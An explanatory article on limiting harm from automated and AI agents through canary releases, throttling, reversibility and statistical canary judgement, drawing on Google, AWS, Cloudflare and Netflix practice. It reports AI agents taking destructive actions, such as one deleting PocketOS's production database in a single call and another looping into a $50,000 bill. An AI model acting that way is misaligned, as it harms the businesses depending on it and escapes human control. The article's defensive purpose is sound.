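# Staged rollout and throttling for limiting the impact of automated agent actions

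## What staged rollout and throttling do, and why automated agents need them

Staged rollout and throttling limit the damage that a wrong action can do to a working computer system. In a staged rollout, an operator applies a change to a small part of the system, checks the result, and then extends the change to larger and larger parts, checking again before each step. Throttling keeps actions below a set rate, such as ten a minute. Both practices come mostly from companies that run large online services, where one mistaken command can reach thousands of machines. They now also matter for agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions on other systems without a person approving each one. An AI agent is an agent that uses a language model to choose its actions.

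Suppose a mail-order company with 200,000 customers has an agent tidy its address records. The agent corrects misspelt streets, fills in missing postcodes and puts every address into one format. Staff try it on 500 sample records and find no mistakes. But the live database includes flats above shops, which the sample lacked, and the agent deletes each flat number, mistaking it for a duplicate of the house number. At 50 records a second, it finishes the whole database in a little over an hour, and the first complaint about a missing parcel comes in the next day.

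More testing would have helped, up to a point. Google runs new software on a fraction of live traffic before releasing it widely. Its *Canarying Releases* explains that some faults get past testing because test environments never match the live system completely and tests do not cover every situation. According to Google's *Testing for Reliability*, a passed test reduces uncertainty only about what it tests.

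The live system also changes after the tests are over. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes a Google script that sent retired network switches to be decommissioned. The underlying data changed, and the script began to match every switch then handling traffic into the datacentres. By luck, the switches kept working and there was no outage. In another case, described in Google's history of its own automation, engineers had set up a very large data store to leave the first disk of each machine unused. A year later, a different piece of automation treated an unused first disk as a sign that the machine was empty, and wiped all the data at once. Google had live copies elsewhere. Testing on the day the engineers configured the disks could not have caught the fault, because the automation that later wiped them did not yet exist.

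So some checking has to happen while the actions take effect, and something has to keep the number of unchecked actions small in the meantime.

### How much can go wrong before someone stops it

A simple bound gives the worst case:

**wrong actions ≤ the smaller of S and B + R × (D + T)**

S is the scope, the number of things the agent can reach. B is the initial burst, the number of actions it can take at once before the rate limit applies, and R is the rate after that. D is the time from the first wrong action until someone or something detects the fault. T is the time from detection until the last action takes effect, including any actions already queued. Multiplying the result by the most harm one action can do gives the maximum total harm. The calculation counts every action as wrong because nobody knows in advance what share of them a fault will affect, so it overstates the harm from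 most faults.

The blast radius of an action or change is what operators call everything it can damage if it is wrong. Tang (2024), in *Blast Radius Reduction for Large-Scale Distributed Systems*, distinguishes between reducing it in space, by isolating parts of a system from each other, and reducing it in time, by recovering quickly. The two sides of the bound correspond roughly to that split. AWS's *What is a cell-based architecture?* compares isolation in space to a ship's bulkheads, which confine the water from a breach to one compartment.

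Suppose each wrong record in the address example costs the company £4 for a second parcel. The agent processes 3,000 records a minute, the error takes a day to detect, and the agent takes five minutes to stop. The table starts from this case and changes one thing at a time.

| Arrangement | Most wrong records | Most harm |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 200,000 | £800,000 |
| Scope: the agent can reach only 2,000 records at first | 2,000 | £8,000 |
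| Rate: a burst of 20, then 10 a minute | 14,470 | £57,880 |
| Detection: an automatic check finds the fault in 10 minutes | 45,000 | £180,000 |
| Stopping: 1 minute instead of 5 | 200,000 | £800,000 |
| Harm per action: the company keeps old addresses, and restoring one costs £0.10 | 200,000 | £20,000 |
| All five changes | 130 | £13 |

Stopping the agent faster achieves nothing by itself, because the agent finished long before anyone looked. The potential harm depends on the agent's rate multiplied by the detection time, so reducing both helps far more than reducing only one. Reducing both brings the worst case down to 170 records and £680.

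Each practice acts mainly on one term. Staged rollout, which usually begins with a canary (the small part of a system that receives a change first), reduces scope. A rate limit reduces the burst and the rate. Monitoring shortens detection time, and a circuit breaker, which halts the agent automatically when errors or volume pass a threshold, shortens stopping time. Keeping old data recoverable reduces the harm per action. The 2,000-record ceiling from staged rollout, however, holds only if the company waits long enough for a fault to show before it enlarges the scope. If detection takes a day and the company moves on after an hour, the ceiling rises to whatever the next stage allows.

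Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports a real case from the security firm Mandiant. An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls to online services in under an hour, with no attacker involved. That is at least 250 calls a minute, at about $3.30 each. If a limit had held the agent to ten calls a minute, an hour of the same loop would have cost about $2,000.

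Detection time depends heavily on which data people monitor, even if they use the same software. On Amazon's cloud, a call appears in the activity log within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later (InfoQ, 2026). An agent making 250 calls a minute would make 1,250 calls during a five-minute delay and 360,000 during a day's delay.

The bound depends on assumptions that often fail in real systems, including that a single action can do only limited harm. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* describes how an AI coding agent deleted the production database of the software firm PocketOS with one call. A limit of one action an hour would not have prevented the deletion.

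Multiplying the harm of one action by the number of actions also assumes that their effects are separate, which is not always true. Perot and Schulman describe a Google engineer who meant to erase one rack of machines in the company's content delivery network, which stores copies of data close to users. A bug in the query selected every machine in the network. Erasing one rack is routine, but erasing all of them slowed users' requests, congested the internal network and took two days to clean up by hand. Running several agents on one system raises a related problem, because three agents that are each limited to ten changes a minute can together make thirty.

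The bound also assumes that a person or program is watching. Otherwise, detection could take indefinitely long, and only the scope would limit the damage. Monitoring is becoming more important as people leave agents alone for longer. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, found that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was working without intervention for longer than before.

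### Which actions people can undo

The harm an action does depends a good deal on whether anyone can undo it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts AI agents' actions into three categories. An action is reversible if another action can restore the exact previous state. It is compensable if exact restoration is impossible but a further action can leave things in an acceptable state, as a refund does after a mistaken charge. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. The distinction has roots in 1980s database theory. Examples in *Task-State Governance* (2026) include unticking a box on a form not yet submitted (reversible), sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification (compensable) and deleting an account's archive (irreversible).

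A wrong action can become harder to repair over time. If the mail-order company catches a wrong address within the hour, it can restore the old one before any harm is done. Once a parcel has gone out, the company can send another and apologise. If the parcel contained medical papers and a neighbour has read them, the company cannot undo the disclosure. Slow detection therefore lets more wrong actions through and gives each one time to become harder to repair.

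*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for exactly restoring an earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever is responsible for the action must already have the authority to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed version. Waghmare and Sufi note that an audit log may meet only the first requirement.

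Restoring even a complete backup can cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored saved copies of files that someone else had edited after the agent, this erased the later edits every time. A more careful method, which compared the versions and removed only the agent's changes, preserved the later edits when they were in separate paragraphs from the agent's. When the agent and the other editor had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. These were small, artificial tests, but the problem is general. A company that restores yesterday's address book also loses every correction customers have made since.

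Agents' actions may be exactly reversible less often than people expect. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools available to AI agents. Of the 203 that change anything, they classed 115 as irreversible and only 31 as exactly restorable. These labels are unreliable drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, 67 were more severe and six were milder. Researchers have given recovery little attention. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, counted only 27 works out of 435 with any mechanism for rollback (returning a system to an earlier state), and even fewer that could undo effects on outside systems.

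### How AI agents differ from scripts and from people

Much of this applies to any automation. Google's own history calls automation a force multiplier and adds that multiplying force does not make it more accurate. A script at least behaves consistently. An engineer can read it to see what it will touch, and once someone corrects an error in the code, that error stays corrected. People are less consistent, but they are also slow, which is a safeguard. In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, Willison (2026) approvingly quotes the programmer Mario Zechner, who calls a human "a bottleneck" on mistakes because one person can introduce only so many into a body of code in a day. A group of agents removes that limit, and small errors pile up before anyone feels the effects.

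An AI agent combines a script's speed with some of a person's unpredictability. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the PocketOS database, lists the differences the company sees between agents and people who use its service. Agents move faster and take more steps. Their actions are less closely tied to the task they were given, because they work from an interpretation of it that can drift. They are often wrong about which systems a business depends on. After a mistake, they tend to keep going and may make matters worse, while a person tends to stop and ask for help.

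These are a practitioner's impressions, from a company whose own system had just carried out a destructive command without delay. Abdelwahab gives no error rates for people and agents doing the same work, and people also misjudge blast radius, as the engineer with the one rack of machines did. The point about speed needs less support. In *AI in SRE*, an account of how Google keeps its services running, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues likewise warn that an AI agent's failure can spread further and faster than a human operator's.

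An engineer can usually work out a script's scope by reading its code. An AI agent's task only loosely determines its actions, so the safe assumption is that its scope includes everything its credentials permit, whatever its instructions mention. If an agent is told to tidy addresses but its password also permits deleting accounts, deletion is within its scope. Papapanagiotou and colleagues therefore rule out giving agents their developers' standing credentials, and want access granted on demand with only the necessary permissions.

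### Asking permission and denying access

Limiting an agent's effects is one of several ways to control it. The company could also require a person to approve each action or deny the agent access to the live database.

Approval works badly at high volume. At ten seconds a record, a clerk would need about fourteen working weeks to approve 200,000 address changes, and would stop reading carefully before the end. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, but most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so the figure alone proves little. An Anthropic test that Hyrax describes gives stronger evidence. People caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, blocking about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.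 An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic had a stake in that comparison because it was arguing for the classifier as the new default, but the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed. People seem to read plans but approve the individual steps with little scrutiny, which suggests asking them to review only the few decisions that need their attention.

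Denying an agent access to a system is safer, and for many systems it is the right answer, but it makes the agent less useful and requires upkeep. For example, an agent with no access to the address book can't correct it. Anthropic's engineers describe their sandbox, which isolates an agent's tools from everything else, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

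Bounding the effects means letting the agent do the work and accepting that some of it will be wrong. That is reasonable for addresses, where 130 errors are a nuisance. It is a poor way to control an agent that can empty the company's bank account, because even one wrong action is too many. Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy that makes a similar distinction. An agent may carry out exactly restorable actions and report them afterwards. It should ask before taking compensable actions, or stay within a budget that someone has approved in advance. It should never take irreversible actions on its own authority.

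## Canary releases: trying a change on a small part first

A company that lets an agent change live data, accepting that some changes will be wrong, has to decide which records, machines or customers the changes reach first. In a canary release, the operator first applies a change to a small part of the system, the canary, and leaves the rest, the control, unchanged. The name comes from the birds that miners took underground, which were overcome by gas sooner than people were.

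Google describes the process as a partial trial with a time limit, followed by a decision. It has four steps:

1. The operator chooses the canary, which might be 5% of incoming requests, one machine in twenty or the customers in one town.
2. The operator deploys the change to the canary alone.
3. For a set period, monitoring software compares the canary with the control on measures such as the share of requests that fail.
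4. If the two behave alike, the operator extends the change to a larger part of the system. If the canary does clearly worse, the operator rolls the change back, or pauses and asks an engineer to investigate.

In Google's worked example, a small web service has a new version that fails 20% of requests. If engineers send that version only 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 20% × 5% = 1%. Suppose the service handles 1,000 requests a minute, and engineers need ten minutes to notice the fault and roll back. In that time, a full release would fail 2,000 requests and the canary release would fail 100. This calculation assumes an even load and counts only failed requests. If the fault leaked customers' private data instead, exposing 5% of customers could still be a disaster.

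Sending only a small share of traffic to the canary also makes a fault harder to see. If the canary handles 5% of requests and fails 20% of them, the error rate for the whole service is only about 1%, which may look like ordinary noise on a graph. Monitoring therefore has to separate requests by version, so that the canary's 20% failure rate can be compared with the control's rate of almost zero.

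An operator could instead replace the whole system and compare its behaviour before and after, but other conditions also change over time. After a Monday release, for example, the operator would be comparing a working day with a weekend. Blue/green deployment has this weakness. The operator keeps two complete copies of the system, installs the new version on the idle one and switches all the traffic to it. The operator can roll back easily by switching the traffic back, but this method needs twice as many machines, and a fault reaches every customer at once. Moving the traffic gradually turns it into a canary release.

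### Choosing the canary's size and timing

A canary gives useful information only if it resembles the rest of the system. The mail-order company's agent went wrong on flats above shops, so a canary of 2,000 records from a suburb of detached houses would have shown no fault. A random sample of 2,000 records from the whole database would probably have included some of those flats.

How long a canary should run depends on how quickly evidence arrives. A busy service can gather a fair sample in minutes, while a quiet one may need days. Similar requests give a clear result sooner than varied ones. For slow jobs such as video encoding, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one job takes. Performance faults usually appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs only at a quiet time, such as three in the morning, may miss them.

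How often a team releases software limits how long each canary can run. A team with a new version every day can't spend a week on each canary. A team that releases twenty times a day and runs its canaries one after another can give each little more than an hour.

Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time. Suppose one team tries a new payment page on some customers while another tries a new address form, and some customers get both. If those customers' orders start to fail, neither team can tell which change is responsible. With several canaries running, engineers also have to remember which parts of the system have which changes, which is hardest during an emergency.

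These requirements conflict because a larger and longer canary is more representative but exposes more people to a fault. Google works around this by using several stages. The first is very small and is used to catch obvious problems, such as crashes and failed requests. Later stages are larger and can reveal subtler problems, though deciding how big a difference should count requires statistical judgement.

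Even a well-chosen canary can give misleading results if it shares databases or networks with the control. A faulty canary may overload a shared database and slow both groups equally, so comparing them shows no difference. Google recommends also checking the service against fixed targets, such as a maximum acceptable failure rate.

### Amazon's pipeline

*Automating safe, hands-off deployments*, by Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes in detail staged releases on a much larger system. AWS announced the article in June 2020 (*New Amazon Builders’ Library Article*, 2020) and reprinted it in a submission to NIST, the US standards agency (AWS, 2021). Once a colleague has approved a piece of code, nobody has to approve or watch its release. An automated pipeline tests the code, installs it on live machines and removes it if something goes wrong, so the pipeline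 is itself an agent.

AWS divides its cloud into regions, which are separate geographical areas, and each region into availability zones, which are groups of data centres built to fail independently. In 2020 it had 24 regions and 76 zones. Its main aim was to keep a bad release from harming several regions at once, or several zones in the same region. Releasing to one zone at a time would have been safest but could have taken weeks. AWS grouped the regions into waves of growing size instead, as in this sample pipeline:

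| Wave | Where the change goes | Minimum wait afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One region with few requests | 12 hours |
| 2 | One region with many requests | 2 to 4 hours |
| 3 | Three regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| 4 | Up to 12 regions | 2 to 4 hours |
| 5 | All remaining regions | 2 to 4 hours |

The pipeline deploys the change to the quiet region first, to limit any harm when real customers start using it. It then deploys to the busy region, where customers will very likely use every part of the new code. Within each region, it changes only one zone, or one smaller unit, at a time.

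Each wave begins with a single machine, which typically handles at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone. If traffic were spread evenly over the 76 zones, a tenth of one zone's requests would be about 0.13% of the worldwide total. The pipeline waits at least an hour, then replaces the other machines in batches of up to 33%. At least 66% keep serving customers throughout, which is enough because AWS gives every service the capacity to survive losing a zone. Some teams install new code on only 5% of machines at a time but restore the old code on 33% at a time to make rollbacks much faster.

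During these waits, called bake time, the pipeline monitors for faults that develop slowly. The longest wait comes early, when AWS knows least about the change. The minimum waits for the five waves total 25 to 33 hours, including the hour after each single-machine stage. With further waits within each wave and limits on when releases may start, a typical worldwide rollout takes four or five business days. Larger or more critical services take longer.

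Waiting for a set time reveals little if nobody uses the new code, so the pipeline can also require a minimum amount of activity, such as 100 requests to create a new item, before it moves on. A hundred requests will almost certainly reveal a fault that affects one request in five, but probably won't reveal one that affects one in a thousand.

Each service has limits for measures that include failed requests, slow responses, and processor and memory use. When a measure passes its limit, an alarm alerts an engineer and the pipeline starts restoring the previous version, often before the engineer has begun work. An alarm in any of a team's services rolls back all the releases that team has in progress in the region, so nobody has to work out first which release caused the problem. The single-machine stage needs its own alarms because, as Google's example illustrates, one bad machine may barely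 affect the figures for the whole service.

The pipeline also restricts when a release may start. It blocks new releases while the team's alarm is active, although developers can override the block to release a fix. Teams exclude nights, weekends and office holidays because engineers respond more slowly then. Many also exclude Fridays and late afternoons, since a fault may take hours to appear. If the release window is very short, changes pile up while it is closed and then go out together, which makes problems more likely.

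A team can shorten the bake times for an urgent change, such as a security fix, but the change still passes through every stage. Very senior engineers review the code, the urgency and the likely damage. The team keeps other changes out of the pipeline and watches the release itself.

Several ordinary releases can be under way at once, but they follow each other through the pipeline. A new set of changes enters the first step of wave 1 only after the previous set has moved on to the second step, so the overlap need not conflict with Google's advice.

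Amazon's practice has developed since 2020. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* is a transcript of a talk by engineers from S3, AWS's storage service, which by then had millions of servers in 39 regions. Before releasing to the first live region, S3 now installs the new version in every region on production machines that receive only artificial test requests. This shows whether the software can connect to the systems it needs in each region, including separate government clouds that would otherwise get the release late. (Amazon calls these artificial tests canaries too.) AWS's guidance for customers, *OPS06-BP03 Employ safe deployment strategies*, lists releasing a faulty change to all of production at once as a common mistake.

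Amazon still has bad releases, including a six-hour failure of its retail website in March 2026 that left millions of customers unable to check out or see prices, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon blamed a software deployment, according to Legal Insurrection's *Amazon Implements 90-Day Code Safety Reset after AI-Related Incidents*, and announced in an internal document temporary "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 important systems. Internal documents also linked a run of incidents to AI-assisted changes, but Amazon replied that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools and that faulty AI-written code was not the cause. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) reported that senior engineers would now have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior developers, which Amazon also disputed.

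### Feature flags and cells

Operators can stage a change only if they can divide the system it affects. They can send new code to only some machines, or they can use feature flags. A flag, as AWS's *Implement change* explains, is a setting that turns part of a program on or off. A team installs new code everywhere with the flag off, so customers notice nothing, and then turns the flag on for a few customers. If the feature causes problems, the team turns the flag off without reinstalling the old version.

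The mail-order company could put its agent's treatment of duplicate house numbers behind a flag. Staff could then stop the agent from deleting flat numbers while it continued to correct spellings. The flag would not restore the numbers the agent had already deleted.

Changing a flag also changes the live system, and it can be just as dangerous as deploying new code. Amazon therefore gives flags and other settings their own staged pipeline, with the same automatic rollback.

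With flags, customers who have the new feature usually still share machines and databases with those who don't. Cells separate the infrastructure too, because each cell is an independent copy of the service and handles only some of the customers. If a company has ten equal cells and releases to one first, a fault that stays inside that cell affects a tenth of customers. Cells also make the comparison with the control cleaner, because a canary in one cell can't overload another cell's database.

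### Running two versions side by side

During a staged rollout, the old and new versions run at the same time, sometimes for days. Google points out that a customer's first request may go to the canary and the next to the control, so each version must be able to handle any changes the other has made.

Suppose the mail-order company releases a new address program that stores flat numbers in a separate field, which the old program doesn't read. If a customer saves an address through a machine running the new program, and a machine running the old one prints the label, the label will lack the flat number. Rolling back makes this worse, because every machine then runs the old program while the newly saved addresses keep their new format.

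The company can avoid the problem by splitting the release in two. It first installs a version that can read both formats but still writes the old one. Once every machine has that version, it releases another that writes the new format. If the company then has to roll back, it returns to a version that can read everything in the database.

Amazon checks for such conflicts before a release reaches customers. In its last test environment, it installs the new code on one machine and leaves the old code on the others for perhaps half an hour or an hour. Liguori's sample checklist for code reviewers also includes checking whether engineers can roll the change back without trouble once it is live.

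### What happens when a change skips the stages

In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The company already released its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that its frequent updates on new kinds of attack did not go through those stages. The company sent out the faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024).

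According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update made the software check a 21st piece of information when the program supplied only 20. Looking for the missing one crashed Windows. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked because they accepted any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to look at it. A canary of a few hundred ordinary computers would very probably have revealed the fault, since the crash came the next time the software ran the check. Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair the others. It took until 29 July for about 99% of the usual number to be back online. CrowdStrike has since introduced canary tests, release to successively wider groups of computers, and bake time for these updates.

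Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had two similar failures in late 2025. Cloudflare (2025) reported that its engineers were gradually changing permissions in a database on 18 November. Every five minutes, a query on that database produced a file that helped Cloudflare's software recognise bots. The new permissions made the query return duplicate entries, so the file, which normally had about 60 entries, exceeded the software's limit of 200 entries. Cloudflare sent the file to every machine on its network, and much of the software that read it crashed.

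Staging the database change gave no protection, because the file built from the database went everywhere at once. Staging also made the fault harder to diagnose, because the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that engineers had already updated. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and the engineers at first suspected an attack. Customers began to see errors at 11:28 UTC, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Cloudflare called it its worst outage since 2019.

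The second failure, on 5 December, began while Cloudflare was gradually increasing how much of each web request its firewall could examine, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so engineers turned it off. Unlike the security change, which went out in stages, this one went through a system that sends settings to the whole network within seconds. Turning off the tool exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. The outage affected about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served and lasted roughly 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

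The setting went live at 08:47 and reached every machine by 08:48. Automatic alerts arrived at 08:50. Faster detection could have shortened the outage but could hardly have limited how much traffic it affected. If Cloudflare had started with 1% of its machines, the same 25-minute outage would have affected about 0.28% of traffic, assuming an even spread. The bug affected only customers who were on an older version of Cloudflare's software and also used a particular set of security rules, so a canary would have revealed it only if its machines served such customers.

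All three failures happened at companies that already released software in stages but treated settings and data differently. They did so because attackers move quickly and defences have to keep up. But Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published two weeks after the second outage, concluded that near-instant changes are rarely necessary. Many automated agents also change settings and data. In November, software was producing and distributing a new file every few minutes, and no engineer chose to send out the faulty one.

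Cloudflare already released software first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with free customers. It decided to release changes to settings the same way. The team responsible for a service defines the signs of success and failure, the order of the rollout and what to do if it fails. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, by May 2026 the company had built Snapstone, a tool that packages changes to settings, releases them gradually and reverses them automatically when monitoring finds a problem. Software that receives an unreadable file now keeps using the last good one where possible.

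Cloudflare has also begun dividing services into separate copies for different groups of customers. Workers, which runs customers' own programs, has a copy that serves only free users, and new versions go there first. In one week, Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of Workers this way. The company expects a broken release to reach only a small percentage of free users before the system automatically rolls it back. But if only paying customers use a feature, a fault in it won't show up until a later stage.

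Cloudflare says that a file like November's would now disrupt only a small percentage of traffic. The design makes that plausible, but it is the company's forecast about its own system. Limiting a change to one place also doesn't guarantee that its effects stay there. In January 2026, an automated configuration error at Cloudflare's Miami data centre caused one router to leak internet routes, the directions that networks give each other for sending traffic.

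Not every company needs a system like Snapstone. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* argues that rolling out settings in stages makes little sense for smaller companies, because building the system to do it slows down work on their products. But a small company can run a canary by hand. The mail-order company could let its agent correct 2,000 randomly chosen addresses and wait until enough of those customers had received parcels before giving it the other 198,000.

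## How a canary is judged, and how much it can miss

Once the mail-order company has let its agent correct 2,000 addresses, it has to decide how many parcels must arrive safely before the agent gets the rest. Suppose a fault affects a share p of cases, and the cases are independent. One case escapes the fault with probability 1 − p, and n cases all escape it with probability (1 − p)^n. So the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

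**1 − (1 − p)^n**

| Cases observed | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 fault | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 fault | Upper limit on the failure rate if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.03% |

The last column shows which failure rates a clean result rules out with 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n cases all pass is (1 − p)^n. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n. If 2,000 parcels arrive without a problem, the failure rate is probably below 0.15%, which still allows nearly 300 wrong addresses among the other 198,000. If only 500 of the customers have ordered anything, the limit is 0.6%, or nearly 1,200 wrong addresses.

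These calculations assume that a single failure is enough to reveal the fault. On most services some requests fail even without the fault, so the operator has to compare two failure rates, which takes far more data. Suppose the control fails 1% of requests and the canary fails 2%. With a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the operator needs about 1,800 requests from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the canary fails 1.1%, the operator needs about 128,000 from each group.

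Two machine-learning models are easier to compare when both process the same cases, because only the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong matter. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calculates that 600 cases with known answers have an 80% chance of revealing an accuracy difference of 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on how often the models differ. By the same formula, detecting a one-point difference takes roughly 1,700 to 6,800 cases. These figures assume a lenient test that wrongly finds a difference between equally good models about 16% of the time. A test with a 5% false-positive rate needs about twice as many cases.

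### Choosing what to compare

Google advises engineers to rank metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and to use perhaps a dozen at most. Failed requests and slow responses usually rank high. Processor use is a weaker choice because it can rise without harming anyone. Error codes need care because a "page not found" error may mean that the new version has lost a page, or that somebody has posted a misspelt link on a popular forum. The measurement period also matters. If a canary runs for 30 minutes, an errors-per-hour metric includes errors from before the canary began.

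Sometimes the best metric is what customers do. *The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) describes an incident in which a manual fix accidentally emptied part of the data behind Netflix's catalogue, and viewers could not play the affected titles. Netflix's canaries for new code missed the problem because no code had changed. Netflix now tries each new version of the catalogue data on a canary and compares how many viewers successfully start playing something. This worked better than error rates, since the catalogue service may return bad data without reporting an error. Engineers then deliberately corrupted the data in tests that used about 0.2% of worldwide traffic. The canary detected the damage in 2.5 to 4 minutes, whereas Netflix's usual canary analysis takes 30 to 60 minutes.

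The choice of control matters as much as the metric. Running the canary and the control at the same time removes the differences between weekdays and weekends that spoil a before-and-after comparison. But a program that has just started also behaves differently from one that has run for weeks. For example, its caches of recently used data are empty, so it may be slow at first even if the new code is fine. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, part of the manual for a release tool that Netflix and Google built, advises against using the existing machines as the control. It recommends starting a fresh copy of the old version alongside the canary, on the same number of machines and with the same traffic.

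### How Google and Netflix automate the verdict

In 2018 Google's Canary Analysis Service was judging hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A release tool tells the service which machines have the change and which don't. The service compares the two groups over at least five minutes and returns a pass or a fail, with no probability. One failed check fails the whole canary. Engineers can choose the checks, but by default the service runs dozens of tests on common metrics, such as crashes and failed requests, and disregards results that are normal for that program. The defaults save engineers from having to know statistics, but if somebody keeps retrying a faulty release, the service eventually treats the fault as normal.

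Netflix and Google released Kayenta the same year, as an open-source successor to Netflix's internal system. In the arrangement that Kaul and Phillips, in *Introducing Kayenta*, describe, an operator typically starts three machines with the new version and three with the old one, sends them a small share of traffic, such as 1%, and leaves the rest of the system alone. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* sets out Kayenta's default method:

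1. Kayenta collects the same metrics from both groups. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 measurements of each, and three hours as a starting point for the whole canary.
2. For each metric, it applies the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks all the measurements together and calculates whether the canary's rank higher or lower than chance would explain. The measurements don't have to follow a bell curve, and one extreme value has little influence.
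3. It estimates the typical difference between the groups, with a 98% confidence interval. The metric can fail only if the whole interval lies further from zero than a quarter of the estimate. If the canary seems 40 milliseconds slower, an interval of 15 to 65 milliseconds counts as a real difference and one of 5 to 75 does not.
4. The operator can also set a minimum size, so that a slowdown of less than 20%, for example, doesn't count.
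5. The share of metrics that pass gives each group of metrics a score out of 100, and a weighted average of the groups gives the final score.

Spinnaker suggests failing a canary immediately if it scores below 75 and requiring a final score of at least 95. But if an operator puts 20 metrics in one group and one fails, the score is 95 and the canary passes, even if the failed metric is the error rate. Operators can prevent this by marking a metric as critical, which sets the score to zero if that metric fails badly enough.

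Kayenta also passes a metric when the evidence is too weak to fail it. In one of Spinnaker's examples, responses are 23% slower and the operator's limit is 20%, but the metric passes because the measurements vary so much. Missing data can also make a metric pass. Operators can tell Kayenta to treat missing measurements as zero, which makes sense for errors, since a healthy program may record none. But if the error counter is broken, the release appears to have no errors. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a canary system for robots and other physical agents, promotes a new version even if it received no traffic during its trial. With n = 0, the 3/n rule gives no limit on the failure rate. Amazon prevents such promotions by requiring a minimum number of requests.

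### What false alarms cost

A stricter test catches more faults but also rejects more good releases. Suppose each metric has a 2% chance of failing by accident. If a canary must pass 12 independent metrics, a good release fails 1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 22% of the time. With 50 metrics, it fails 64% of the time.

Most canary alarms can be false even when the false alarm rate is low, because most releases are good. If 20 of 1,000 releases are bad, and the canary catches 18 of them but also rejects 5% of the good ones, 49 of the 67 alarms are false.

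Engineers soon stop investigating alarms like these. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that false alarms are the main burden of running Meta's release checks. Each one pauses or reverses a release and delays those queued behind it. Some came from thresholds that ordinary variation could cross, and others from canaries too small to give a steady reading. Meta began labelling each alarm as true or false, based partly on what happened next, such as whether an engineer retried the same change after a rollback.

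Over a year, Meta reduced its false alarm rate from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers checked 500 random failures and found that the company's own figure was only slightly too low. Loosening every threshold would also lower the false alarm rate, so a lower rate does not by itself mean better checks. Meta therefore lets engineers replay a proposed check on 30 days of past data to see how many real faults it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised.

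The choice of statistical test affects both false alarms and missed problems. *Exploring Statistical Change Point Detection Techniques for Performance Anomaly Detection at Mozilla* (2026) examined alerts from Mozilla's performance tests, which run before release and are not canaries. It classed 56.3% of the alerts as true, 12.5% as false and 31.2% as uncertain, and engineers had also found slowdowns that the tests missed. One possible reason is that Mozilla used Student's t-test, which assumes bell-shaped data with equal spread in both groups. CloudKitchens, a company that processes restaurant orders, also considered the t-test but got the fewest false alarms from Mann-Whitney. Dauginis and Chen explain in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that the company later added Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions, such as the share of requests that fail, and worked much better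 on small samples.

CloudKitchens also limits what an unproven check can do. A new check only records its result. If it performs well, it is allowed to alert an engineer. Only the most reliable checks can roll back a release automatically.

Operators can test the judge before relying on it. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley recommend running the judge on a version with a known fault, which it should reject, and on two identical copies of the current version, which it should pass.

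### Checking while the canary is still running

Repeating the test every few minutes and stopping at the first bad result can catch a badly broken release without a three-hour wait, but it also causes more false alarms. A test with a 5% false alarm rate has that rate only if the operator uses it once. Each repetition is another chance for a good release to produce a bad result at random.

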